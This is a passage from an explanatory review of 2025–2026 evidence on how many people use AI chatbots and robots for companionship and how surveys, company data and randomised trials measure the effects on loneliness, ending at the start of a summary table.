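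### Elon University's 27 per cent

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports the broadest recent American survey of these uses, from Elon University in North Carolina. The polling company YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users between 18 and 22 May 2026 and narrowed them to a sample of 4,031 matched to the population. It then selected the people the university calls AI companion users.

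Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) selected people who used language models such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least occasionally and had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, discussing feelings, roleplaying situations they might face, and romantic chat. Twenty-seven per cent of adult internet users qualified, including 38 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 and 14 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

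Elon University (2026) announced the result as the share of internet users with "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. The selection criteria were too broad to support that description, since someone who had spent one evening asking ChatGPT for limericks would have qualified.

Amusement was by far the most common of the seven purposes, named by 66 per cent of the group. The published tables do not give the share who named only amusement, but it must lie between about 4 and 62 per cent. It cannot be higher because 38 per cent of the group had asked for personal advice. The lower limit comes from people who use chatbots only a few times a year, who make up 8 per cent of the group. Among these light users, the other six purposes add up to 56 per cent, so at least 44 per cent must have named only amusement, even if nobody chose two of the six. The range is very wide, and how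 to interpret the 27 per cent depends on where the true share falls.

The individual answers are more useful. Percentages of the group sound large in headlines, so the right-hand column below shows them multiplied by 0.27, as percentages of all adult internet users.

| Answer | Share of Elon's group | Share of adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for amusement | 66% | 18% |
| Asked for advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
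| Discussed feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Considers AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Used AI for company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| AI has become "somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% | 5% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Two of these rows cover nearly the same question but show very different results. Early in the questionnaire, people chose between three descriptions of their relationship with AI. Forty-five per cent chose a tool like a search engine or calculator, 38 per cent mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17 per cent a friend or confidante. Much later, when asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31 per cent said yes.

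The middle option in the first question probably accounts for some of the gap, because it gave people who were fond of a useful program another answer to choose. The order of the questions may also matter, since people reached the direct question after answering dozens of others about whether AI understood them, cared about them and comforted them. Depending on the question used, the share of American internet users who regard AI as a friend could be 5 or 8 per cent, even though the same people answered both questions in the same week.

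Among people with two or fewer close relationships, 44 per cent called AI a friend, compared with 23 per cent of those with six or more. This fits Levy's expectation that artificial partners would appeal most to people with a gap in their emotional lives, though most people with two or fewer close relationships still did not call AI a friend.

### Whether companionship needs its own product

Wilks, Levy and the robot makers imagined a companion as a distinct thing that somebody would build and an owner would acquire. The group in Elon University's survey mostly uses software that companies sell for other purposes. Eighty-three per cent had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64 per cent had used Google's Gemini, but only 8 per cent had used Character.AI. When Rainie and Husser asked which chatbot they used most, 54 per cent named ChatGPT and 1 per cent named Character.AI.

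These questions covered every kind of use. Someone who wrote reports with ChatGPT all day and spent twenty minutes with a Character.AI boyfriend at night would appear in the table as a ChatGPT user. The survey also did not list Replika separately, but only 2 per cent named any chatbot outside the list, so a large uncounted audience for companion apps is unlikely among these adults.

Most people had not tried to turn their chatbot into a character, and 55 per cent had customised nothing. The most common change, made by 28 per cent, was to tell the chatbot how to treat them. Nineteen per cent had given it a name and 16 per cent a gender. Sixty per cent generally used a phone, and 67 per cent mostly typed. Only 1 per cent generally used a device other than a phone or computer, which could include smart speakers, toys and robots.

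For most of this group, companionship is a secondary use of a general chatbot. This makes uptake hard to measure from sales figures, because companion companies' accounts do not cover people who confide in ChatGPT, and many of ChatGPT's users never confide in it.

Headcounts may understate how much people use companion apps, because an app with a small share of users can have a much larger share of the conversation. Character.AI wrote in 2024 that its servers were handling more than 20,000 requests a second, which it put at about a fifth of Google Search's volume. A request is not quite the same as a message, because users can ask for several versions of a reply.

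### Pew's narrower questions

From 17 to 23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 5,119 American adults, including people who do not use the internet. It asked those who use chatbots whether they ever did so for various purposes, one of which was "For companionship" (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Eight per cent of chatbot users, or 4 per cent of all adults, said yes. Twenty per cent of users, or 10 per cent of adults, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that this use was more common among the young.

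The same survey found that a quarter of all adults used chatbots for fun or entertainment. That is almost as many as Elon counted as companion users, so a definition of companion use that includes amusement can produce Elon's total even if very few people use chatbots for companionship.

People may be reluctant to tell a pollster that they use a chatbot for companionship, because the word suggests that they lack human company. Some who talk to ChatGPT every night may think of it as getting advice or passing the time. Pew's 4 per cent is therefore best read as the share of people who would describe their own use as companionship. Even so, that is roughly ten million people in one country, while the IFR counted about 600,000 social and educational robots sold worldwide in 2024.

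Pew also found that 44 per cent of American adults used ChatGPT and 3 per cent used Character.AI. Elon found a similar pattern in a separate sample. In Pew's survey, 13 per cent said they had a vacuum cleaner that uses AI to clean on its own, three times the share who said they turn to a chatbot for companionship.

A third survey of American adults produced a much higher figure by asking about apps. In May 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 people whether they had ever used "AI companion apps", and 35 per cent said they had. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 10 per cent had used one once, 17 per cent had used one several times, and 8 per cent called themselves frequent users.

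This is hard to reconcile with Pew's 3 per cent for one of the best-known companion apps. Verasight counted anyone who had ever tried an AI companion, so its figure may include people who tried Replika or one of its many competitors and gave up. But a more likely explanation for much of the gap is that respondents took "AI companion" to include ChatGPT or the assistant on their phone. That would be an easy mistake to make, since Microsoft has advertised Copilot, its general chatbot, as "your AI companion".

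### Teenagers and young adults

The figures covering the most countries come from a study by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, published in November 2026. Their online survey covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. On its *Boston Children's Hospital* page, Gallup describes the research as a study of how young people make and keep friends, with "emerging AI companionship" as one of its subjects.

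Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 82 per cent of respondents had used AI to look things up, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. He also described the 33 per cent as people who said they had an AI companion, which is a different claim. Having a companion suggests one continuing character, like a Replika, while using AI as a companion could mean turning to ChatGPT for comfort on a single night.

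The ratings suggest that many of these relationships were not very deep. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating than a high or a low one. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the relationship highly, but only 12 per cent of the Poles did. Gallup warned against comparing these ratings with those for human friends, because people may expect different things from the two.

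Countries also differed in how much young people used AI. In the United States, Canada and Britain, about 20 per cent used it every day, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Daily use was almost 40 per cent in Brazil and around 35 per cent in Japan and Italy. The figure of a third of young people across 16 countries is therefore not an estimate for any one country. Most of the other evidence in this field comes from Americans, who were among the least interested.

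A survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a total similar to Gallup's. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had one. Most of those said that some of their friends and family were harder to open up to than the software. The agreement between the surveys adds confidence in how young people answer when asked about AI companions, but it doesn't clarify what they mean by the term.

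In the spring of 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents about technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), gives CHAI, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as its examples of companion platforms. According to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, 72 per cent of the teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

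A few months later, between 25 September and 9 October 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans of the same ages what they had ever used chatbots for. According to its report *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16 per cent had used one for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. Scientific American reported that ChatGPT was by far the most popular product, used by 59 per cent of teenagers.

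Teenagers cannot have abandoned companions on that scale in one summer. The surveys seem to have counted different things, since much of the companion use in the earlier one sounds like ordinary chatbot use. MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* reports that 46 per cent of teen users went to companions as tools or programs, while 33 per cent went to them for social interaction and relationships, a category that included practising conversation and role-playing.

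Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 avoids the difficulty by asking about chatbots and companions in one question. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65 per cent had used one or the other in their free time, and that 47 per cent of teenagers did so at least weekly. The figures are a good measure of how far chatbots have spread among children, but they cannot show how many children use them for company.

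There is some reason to doubt that most children are devoted to AI chatbots. Only 11 per cent of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it a lot, and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. When asked which single platform they could not live without, 4 per cent of the young people named ChatGPT, while 32 per cent of teenagers named YouTube. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most young people use chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, but it combines homework with emotional support, so it shows little about how common either use is.

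### How the definition changes the figure

The surveys covered different people, so their results would not match exactly even if the questions were identical. But age and country cannot explain most of the differences below, because the first five rows all describe American adults in the first half of 2026.

| Survey | People | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | US adults | Ever used an "AI companion app" | 35% |
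| Elon University | US adult internet users | Any of seven uses in six months, including amusement | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Uses Character.AI | 3% |
| Gault, on Gallup's study | Ages 15–22, 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
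| Spark and Stitch Institute, on Common Sense Media's 2025 survey | US, ages 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Pew Research Center | US, ages 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |

Surveys produce the highest figures when they ask about companions as a kind of product, leaving respondents to decide what counts, and much lower figures when they ask about a particular purpose. Purpose is the better guide for judging forecasts about relationships, since Levy's and Turkle's arguments don't depend on whether a confidant is called Replika or ChatGPT.

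None of the headline figures shows how often people use a chatbot for company. Elon found that 36 per cent of its group used chatbots daily, but that includes use for work and research. Verasight let people decide what "frequent" meant. In nearly every row of the table, someone who confided in ChatGPT once therefore counts the same as someone who does so every night.

By a cautious estimate, about one in ten American adults in 2026 has used a chatbot for emotional support or personal advice, and about one in twenty for company. Elon's figures for internet users, 10 per cent for personal advice and 5 per cent for company when lonely, are close to Pew's, although the two surveys used different samples and wording and featured different findings in their headlines.

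### What company records measure

AI companies can observe conversations directly instead of asking people to recall them. In their studies, they have found that personal conversation makes up a small share of general chatbot use.

The largest of these studies is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities. They used an automated classifier to sort messages from more than a million conversations on consumer accounts, so that no researcher had to read them. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role-play for another 0.4 per cent. Practical guidance, information and writing made up most of the rest.

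Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot and classed 2.9 per cent as emotional or personal, a category that included coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. Anthropic also noticed that long conversations that started with advice sometimes turned into companionship. A classifier that gives each conversation one label could miss this change.

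These results contradicted a well-known claim in the Harvard Business Review article *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (Zao-Sanders, 2025), which ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders based the ranking on posts in online forums. People are much more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a breakup than about one that corrected their punctuation, so this method is better for identifying uses that matter to people than for estimating how common those uses are.

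The company figures are far lower than Pew's, but the two can be consistent because the companies measured messages or conversations, while Pew counted people. Suppose that 20 per cent of users sometimes ask for emotional support, as Pew found, and that a tenth of their messages concern it. If everyone sends the same number of messages, emotional support makes up 2 per cent of the total (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure. The tenth is only an illustration, but it shows how a use can be common among people yet account for few messages.

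The absolute numbers are still large. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in the summer of 2025, and 1.9 per cent of that is more than 300 million.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, or around 1.2 million of about 800 million at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It looked for attachment that came at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, a far stricter standard than a survey question about friendship. OpenAI designed the measure itself and had an interest in a low result.

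Jason Phang and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found a similar concentration in an earlier study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which searched more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues. Most users showed few of these cues, and a small group of heavy users produced a disproportionate share.

All of these studies cover general chatbots and end in 2025. Character.AI and Replika, whose records would be the most informative, have not published anything comparable. A partial substitute is *State of AI* (2025), a study by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and enthusiasts access to many different language models. *State of AI* found that role-play accounted for more than half of the text passing through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenRouter's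 customers are a technical minority, and role-play generates a lot of text per person. Still, the contrast with ChatGPT's 0.4 per cent suggests that people who want a fictional character or a lover often use models that are not bound by a general chatbot's rules and that studies of ChatGPT and Claude do not cover.

### Access for minors

Several companies and governments changed the rules for children during 2025 and 2026, so older figures on teenagers' use may not reflect what is now available to them. The biggest change was at Character.AI, which Common Sense Media had criticised for marketing itself to children as young as 13. On 25 November 2025, after lawsuits from bereaved parents, the company stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 and offered them interactive stories instead. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, though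 they could still use its general assistant.

California took a milder approach. Since 1 January 2026, it has required companion chatbot operators that know a user is a minor to tell the user they are talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, partly because its Replika app had no effective way of checking ages.

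Such rules depend on knowing a user's age. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that companion platforms for adults relied on users to report their own ages, so a child could get in by entering a false date of birth. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ages from how people use ChatGPT, and it applies stricter settings to accounts that seem to belong to minors. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but in the survey that the Youth AI Safety Institute published in October 2026, 36 per cent of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion.

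## Predicted and measured effects on users

The number of people who confide in chatbots does not show whether doing so helps them. Levy expected lonely people to benefit from artificial companions and most people to go on loving other people. Turkle expected people to settle for less from one another. Both predicted changes over years, but most experiments since have lasted between fifteen minutes and a month.

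Levy compared having a machine companion with having nobody, while Turkle compared it with having a human relationship. An experiment can therefore support either forecast, depending on what the participants without a machine companion do instead.

### Relief after a conversation

Talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes makes people feel less lonely immediately afterwards. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned people to different 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

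| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot lowered loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider a small effect. A conversation with a stranger had almost exactly the same effect. This fits Levy's claim that it doesn't matter whether people are talking to a person or a machine, at least for fifteen minutes. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their recruits, most of them for failing a comprehension check. The results held when the researchers included those people.

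A larger experiment with 1,381 people helps to explain the relief. The participants all talked to the same language model, but the researchers gave it three sets of instructions. As a caring companion called Jessie, it reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. As a formal assistant, it reduced loneliness by 2.1 points, and when it could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, it made no significant difference. Jessie's users were also far more likely to say they felt heard, and the researchers' analysis suggests that feeling heard mattered more than how competent the chatbot seemed.

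De Freitas and colleagues had run a longer experiment a month earlier, in which 314 people talked to the chatbot Jessie every day for a week while 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Each session lowered loneliness by about six points, but the gap between the two groups did not grow during the week. The chatbot users were about as lonely before their sessions as the people who had no chatbot, so the relief seems to have mostly worn off by the next day.

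### Whether the relief adds up

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that compared a chatbot with both of the alternatives Levy and Turkle had in mind. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student they did not know, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a single sentence in a journal.

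Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Those who talked to the chatbot Sam felt less negative after their chats than students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal, but after two weeks their loneliness had fallen no further than the journal writers' had. This counts against Levy, because keeping such a journal is close to having nobody to talk to. It also supports Turkle's view that a person offers something a machine does not.

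Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words cannot explain the result. The students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people also need to give support to feel that they matter. A fellow student can also become a friend, and *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the participants with human partners exchanged contact details at the end.

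The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, who had met briefly in the laboratory before texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to AI, adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The students were also rarely very lonely on average. Levy's argument was about people like Anthony, who had tried relationships and preferred computers, so a trial of ordinary students provides little evidence about them.

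Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano at Princeton tested Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). For at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, 183 adults either talked to Replika or played word games. Among the 155 who finished, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but their scores on a standard scale of social health did not change accordingly. Users may therefore overstate the benefits.

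Two studies had better results. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes research on severely lonely Chinese college students. Those who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months. These students were much closer to the people Levy had in mind. In the other study, 486 American students either received a wellbeing app called Flourish or went on a waiting list for six weeks, and those with the app reported less loneliness and a greater sense of belonging.

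A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people who receive an app, unlike those waiting for one, may expect to feel better. Flourish also aims to improve wellbeing in general, unlike a companion that only offers conversation. Flourish Science, the app's maker, is sponsoring a further trial to test whether the app works better together with a human friend, according to the registry entry *Study of Student Flourishing*.

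### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

The largest trial examined what happens when a chatbot tries to befriend its users. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers came mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

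The researchers controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and they trained a pattern of changes to those numbers that made the model joke, talk about its supposed feelings and show interest in the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder. The researchers created five versions with different amounts of the pattern and randomly assigned participants to them.

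At first, participants found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Users of the colder chatbots had come to like them more, while the warmer ones had become less appealing. Owners of companion robots experienced a similar novelty effect.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants became sadder about their conversations ending as the month went on, and their sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. People who had talked to those versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. At the end of the study, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. That is better evidence of attachment than the farewells to Laura, the exercise adviser, which users only had to pick from a menu.

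Kirk and colleagues found that friendlier chatbots increased users' attachment but did not improve their mental health. After four weeks, users of the warmer and colder versions differed in emotional health by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations and had nearly the same social health. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot, so this comparison cannot show whether using one at all is good or bad for people.

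Participants who discussed personal and emotional matters with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Confiding in the chatbot may therefore have taken time from something more useful without causing harm, though the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

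Moderately warm chatbots produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were friendlier. The typical 2025 model was over halfway from the study's neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether typing and speaking to ChatGPT affect users differently. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and most did little more.

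People who used ChatGPT's neutral or expressive voice ended the month slightly less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 5. These differences are tiny, and they shrank or reversed among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, especially with the neutral voice. The researchers also adjusted the figures for time spent, which could bias the comparison because the voices led people to talk for longer.

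Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Across all nine groups, both loneliness and time spent with other people fell a little during the month. Every group used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot, holidays or the time of year caused these changes.

The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers assigned only the topic and whether people typed or spoke, and participants decided how long to talk. Someone who fell out with a friend in the second week might have become lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result.

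### Why surveys cannot settle the cause

A survey taken at one time can show that people who use machine companions are lonelier than people who do not, but it cannot show why. The companions may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have looked for companions. Something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may also have caused both.

Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see which change comes first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they report evidence of an effect in both directions. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later, and people who felt less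 connected to others went on to use chatbots more.

The second finding is less surprising. The first depends on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline. They called their analysis exploratory and advised against drawing strong conclusions from it.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, a companion product, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and those who were still heavily involved a year later had lower wellbeing.

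Zhang and colleagues traced this mainly to time spent with other people, which makes their study one of the most direct tests of Turkle's warning. Users who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time spent with others in person. Each standard deviation less of that time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a very small effect, roughly 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured later use, time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so they could not establish that use of the companion came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original users had dropped out, and those who remained may not be typical.

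*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study, in which AI companions improved people's mental health but may also have damaged their offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when people interacted with the chatbot through augmented reality, which places a digital character in the user's surroundings. If users feel better but see less of their friends, Levy's and Turkle's predictions were both partly right.

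Researchers can get closer to establishing cause without running a trial. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied one such method, target trial emulation, to several rounds of an American survey. In this method, researchers first write down the randomised trial they would ideally run, then find people in the existing data who would have qualified for it. They compare later outcomes for those who used AI with those for otherwise similar people who did not. The weakness is that the two groups may still differ in something nobody measured.

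Another method is the quasi-experiment, in which researchers use a change they did not control. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes one that relied on social media posts. Posts can cover much longer periods than most trials, but they show only what people choose to write.

Only a randomised trial in which one group has no chatbot can rule out all of these alternative explanations, and such trials have so far been short. A trial of several years would be hard to run, because researchers cannot easily stop the comparison group from using ChatGPT.

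### Harm to a minority

An average effect of zero can hide benefits to some people and harm to others. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who were harmed by checking how each participant's feelings changed over the month. They found that 23 per cent became sadder about losing the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that could be an early sign of dependence.

That figure does not mean that nearly a quarter of users become dependent, because the researchers sorted participants by whether their scores rose or fell, and small random changes could put somebody in the worrying group. Comparing the chatbot versions is safer. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, and for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warmer chatbot instead of political conversations with a colder one.

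Serious harm is much harder to measure. If a chatbot contributed to a crisis in one user out of 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably include no such case, but a product with 800 million users would have 80,000. Lawsuits by bereaved parents against chatbot companies describe individual cases in detail, but they cannot show how common such cases are or what would have happened without the chatbot. Similarly, a 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, treats dependence and the loss of human contact as documented in some groups of users, but does not estimate how much chatbots cause them in the population as a whole.

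Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with limited social networks who turned to AI companions for emotional support. Levy expected these people to gain the most. The finding is evidence against his prediction but does not disprove it, since these users may have confided in a chatbot because they were already in distress.

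### When companies changed a companion

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, which many users had treated as part of a romantic relationship. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Users complained that their companions had become cold or seemed like different people, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. Reuters reported the reversal, and *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, cites it.

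OpenAI had a similar experience with a general chatbot when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many users found warmer. Some said they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and the share would probably have been higher if free users could have chosen it.

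These reactions are strong evidence of attachment in the strict sense, because the replacements did not satisfy users. Replika's users still had a companion with the same name and appearance. ChatGPT's users had kept their saved memories and received a more capable model. Both groups missed a particular way of talking, which a company can change for millions of users overnight.

Not every complaint was a sign of grief. Some people preferred GPT-4o's writing for their work, and some Replika users objected to losing a feature they had paid for. Upset users were also more likely to post than those who barely noticed. The study by Kirk and colleagues is a useful check because it recruited a broad sample of British adults. These participants became sadder too as the study ended, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. A milder form of the same reaction therefore occurs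 among ordinary users after only a month.

The protests don't show whether the companions had been good for users, since people can also miss things that harmed them. To find out, researchers would have needed to measure users' wellbeing before the change and for months afterwards.

### Paro, ElliQ and older people

The strongest trial of a companion robot took place in 28 Australian care homes. With public research funding, Wendy Moyle of Griffith University and her colleagues studied 415 residents with dementia. They randomly assigned whole homes to receive Paro (a robotic seal), a plush toy that looked the same, or usual care. According to *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes alone with their seal on three afternoons a week for ten weeks.

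The researchers filmed the residents and rated their behaviour. Those with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who received usual care. But its only advantage over the plush toy was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. A standard questionnaire about agitation showed no difference between the groups. Much of the benefit seems to have come from having something soft to hold. A later analysis by the team found the toy slightly better value for money.

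Some residents wore armbands that recorded how much they moved. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a review of trials of several robots, reports that daytime and night-time step counts fell further with Paro. That may be good if residents were pacing because they were agitated, but walking less is not always an improvement for a person in their eighties.

Later researchers have not always included a comparison as demanding as the plush toy. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared residents of Japanese group homes who spent an hour with Paro once a week to residents who did so three times a week. The researchers didn't include a group without Paro because they thought earlier studies had already shown that it worked. Since both groups had Paro, the trial can only show whether more time with it is better, not whether it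 is better than a toy.

The evidence for ElliQ is much weaker. New York State's Office for the Aging, which gives the robot to old people, announced in 2023 that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95 per cent. That figure is more plausibly the share of users who said ElliQ helped than a fall in how lonely they were. Users may well enjoy the robot, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how they would have felt with a telephone call every morning instead. The agency was also evaluating its own programme, and the manufacturer's chief executive co-wrote a 2024 article about ElliQ's effects in a journal on ageing.

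*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants. Most of the trials tested robots, including companion robots for people with dementia. Overall, the machines reduced symptoms of depression by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Programs that trained people's memory and thinking had more consistent results than those that mainly offered company.

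Gou and colleagues found no significant effect on loneliness, but only three of the trials measured it, with about 200 participants between them, and their results disagreed. The true effect could be anything from a very large reduction to a large increase. Studies of voice assistants are somewhat more encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 old people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. Participants chose how often to talk to it, so the study has the same weakness as the surveys.

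### What the public believes

Americans are more likely to think chatbots harm lonely people than help them, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*).

| People who use chatbots for support with | Mostly help | Mostly hurt | Unsure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
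| Stress | 22% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 33% | 14% |
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 27% | 14% |

Adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, yet 49 per cent of them thought chatbots did more to hurt lonely people than to help them. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected chatbots to help lonely people (37 per cent) than to hurt them (25 per cent). Most Americans also share Turkle's broader worry. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey in which 69 per cent expected AI to weaken the bonds between people.

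People are less pessimistic about how chatbots affect them than about how chatbots affect others. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 10 per cent of 496 Americans said that talking to chatbots had made them less lonely, 5 per cent said it had made them lonelier, 45 per cent had noticed no change and 40 per cent had never talked to one. Among those who had, about 17 per cent felt less lonely, 8 per cent felt lonelier and 75 per cent felt no change. News coverage of suicides and lawsuits may explain why people worry more about other users. Neither survey measured loneliness before and after people used chatbots, so both show only what people think and cannot replace the trials.

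### How the predictions compare

The evidence supports the predictions about attachment more clearly than those about its consequences.

| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
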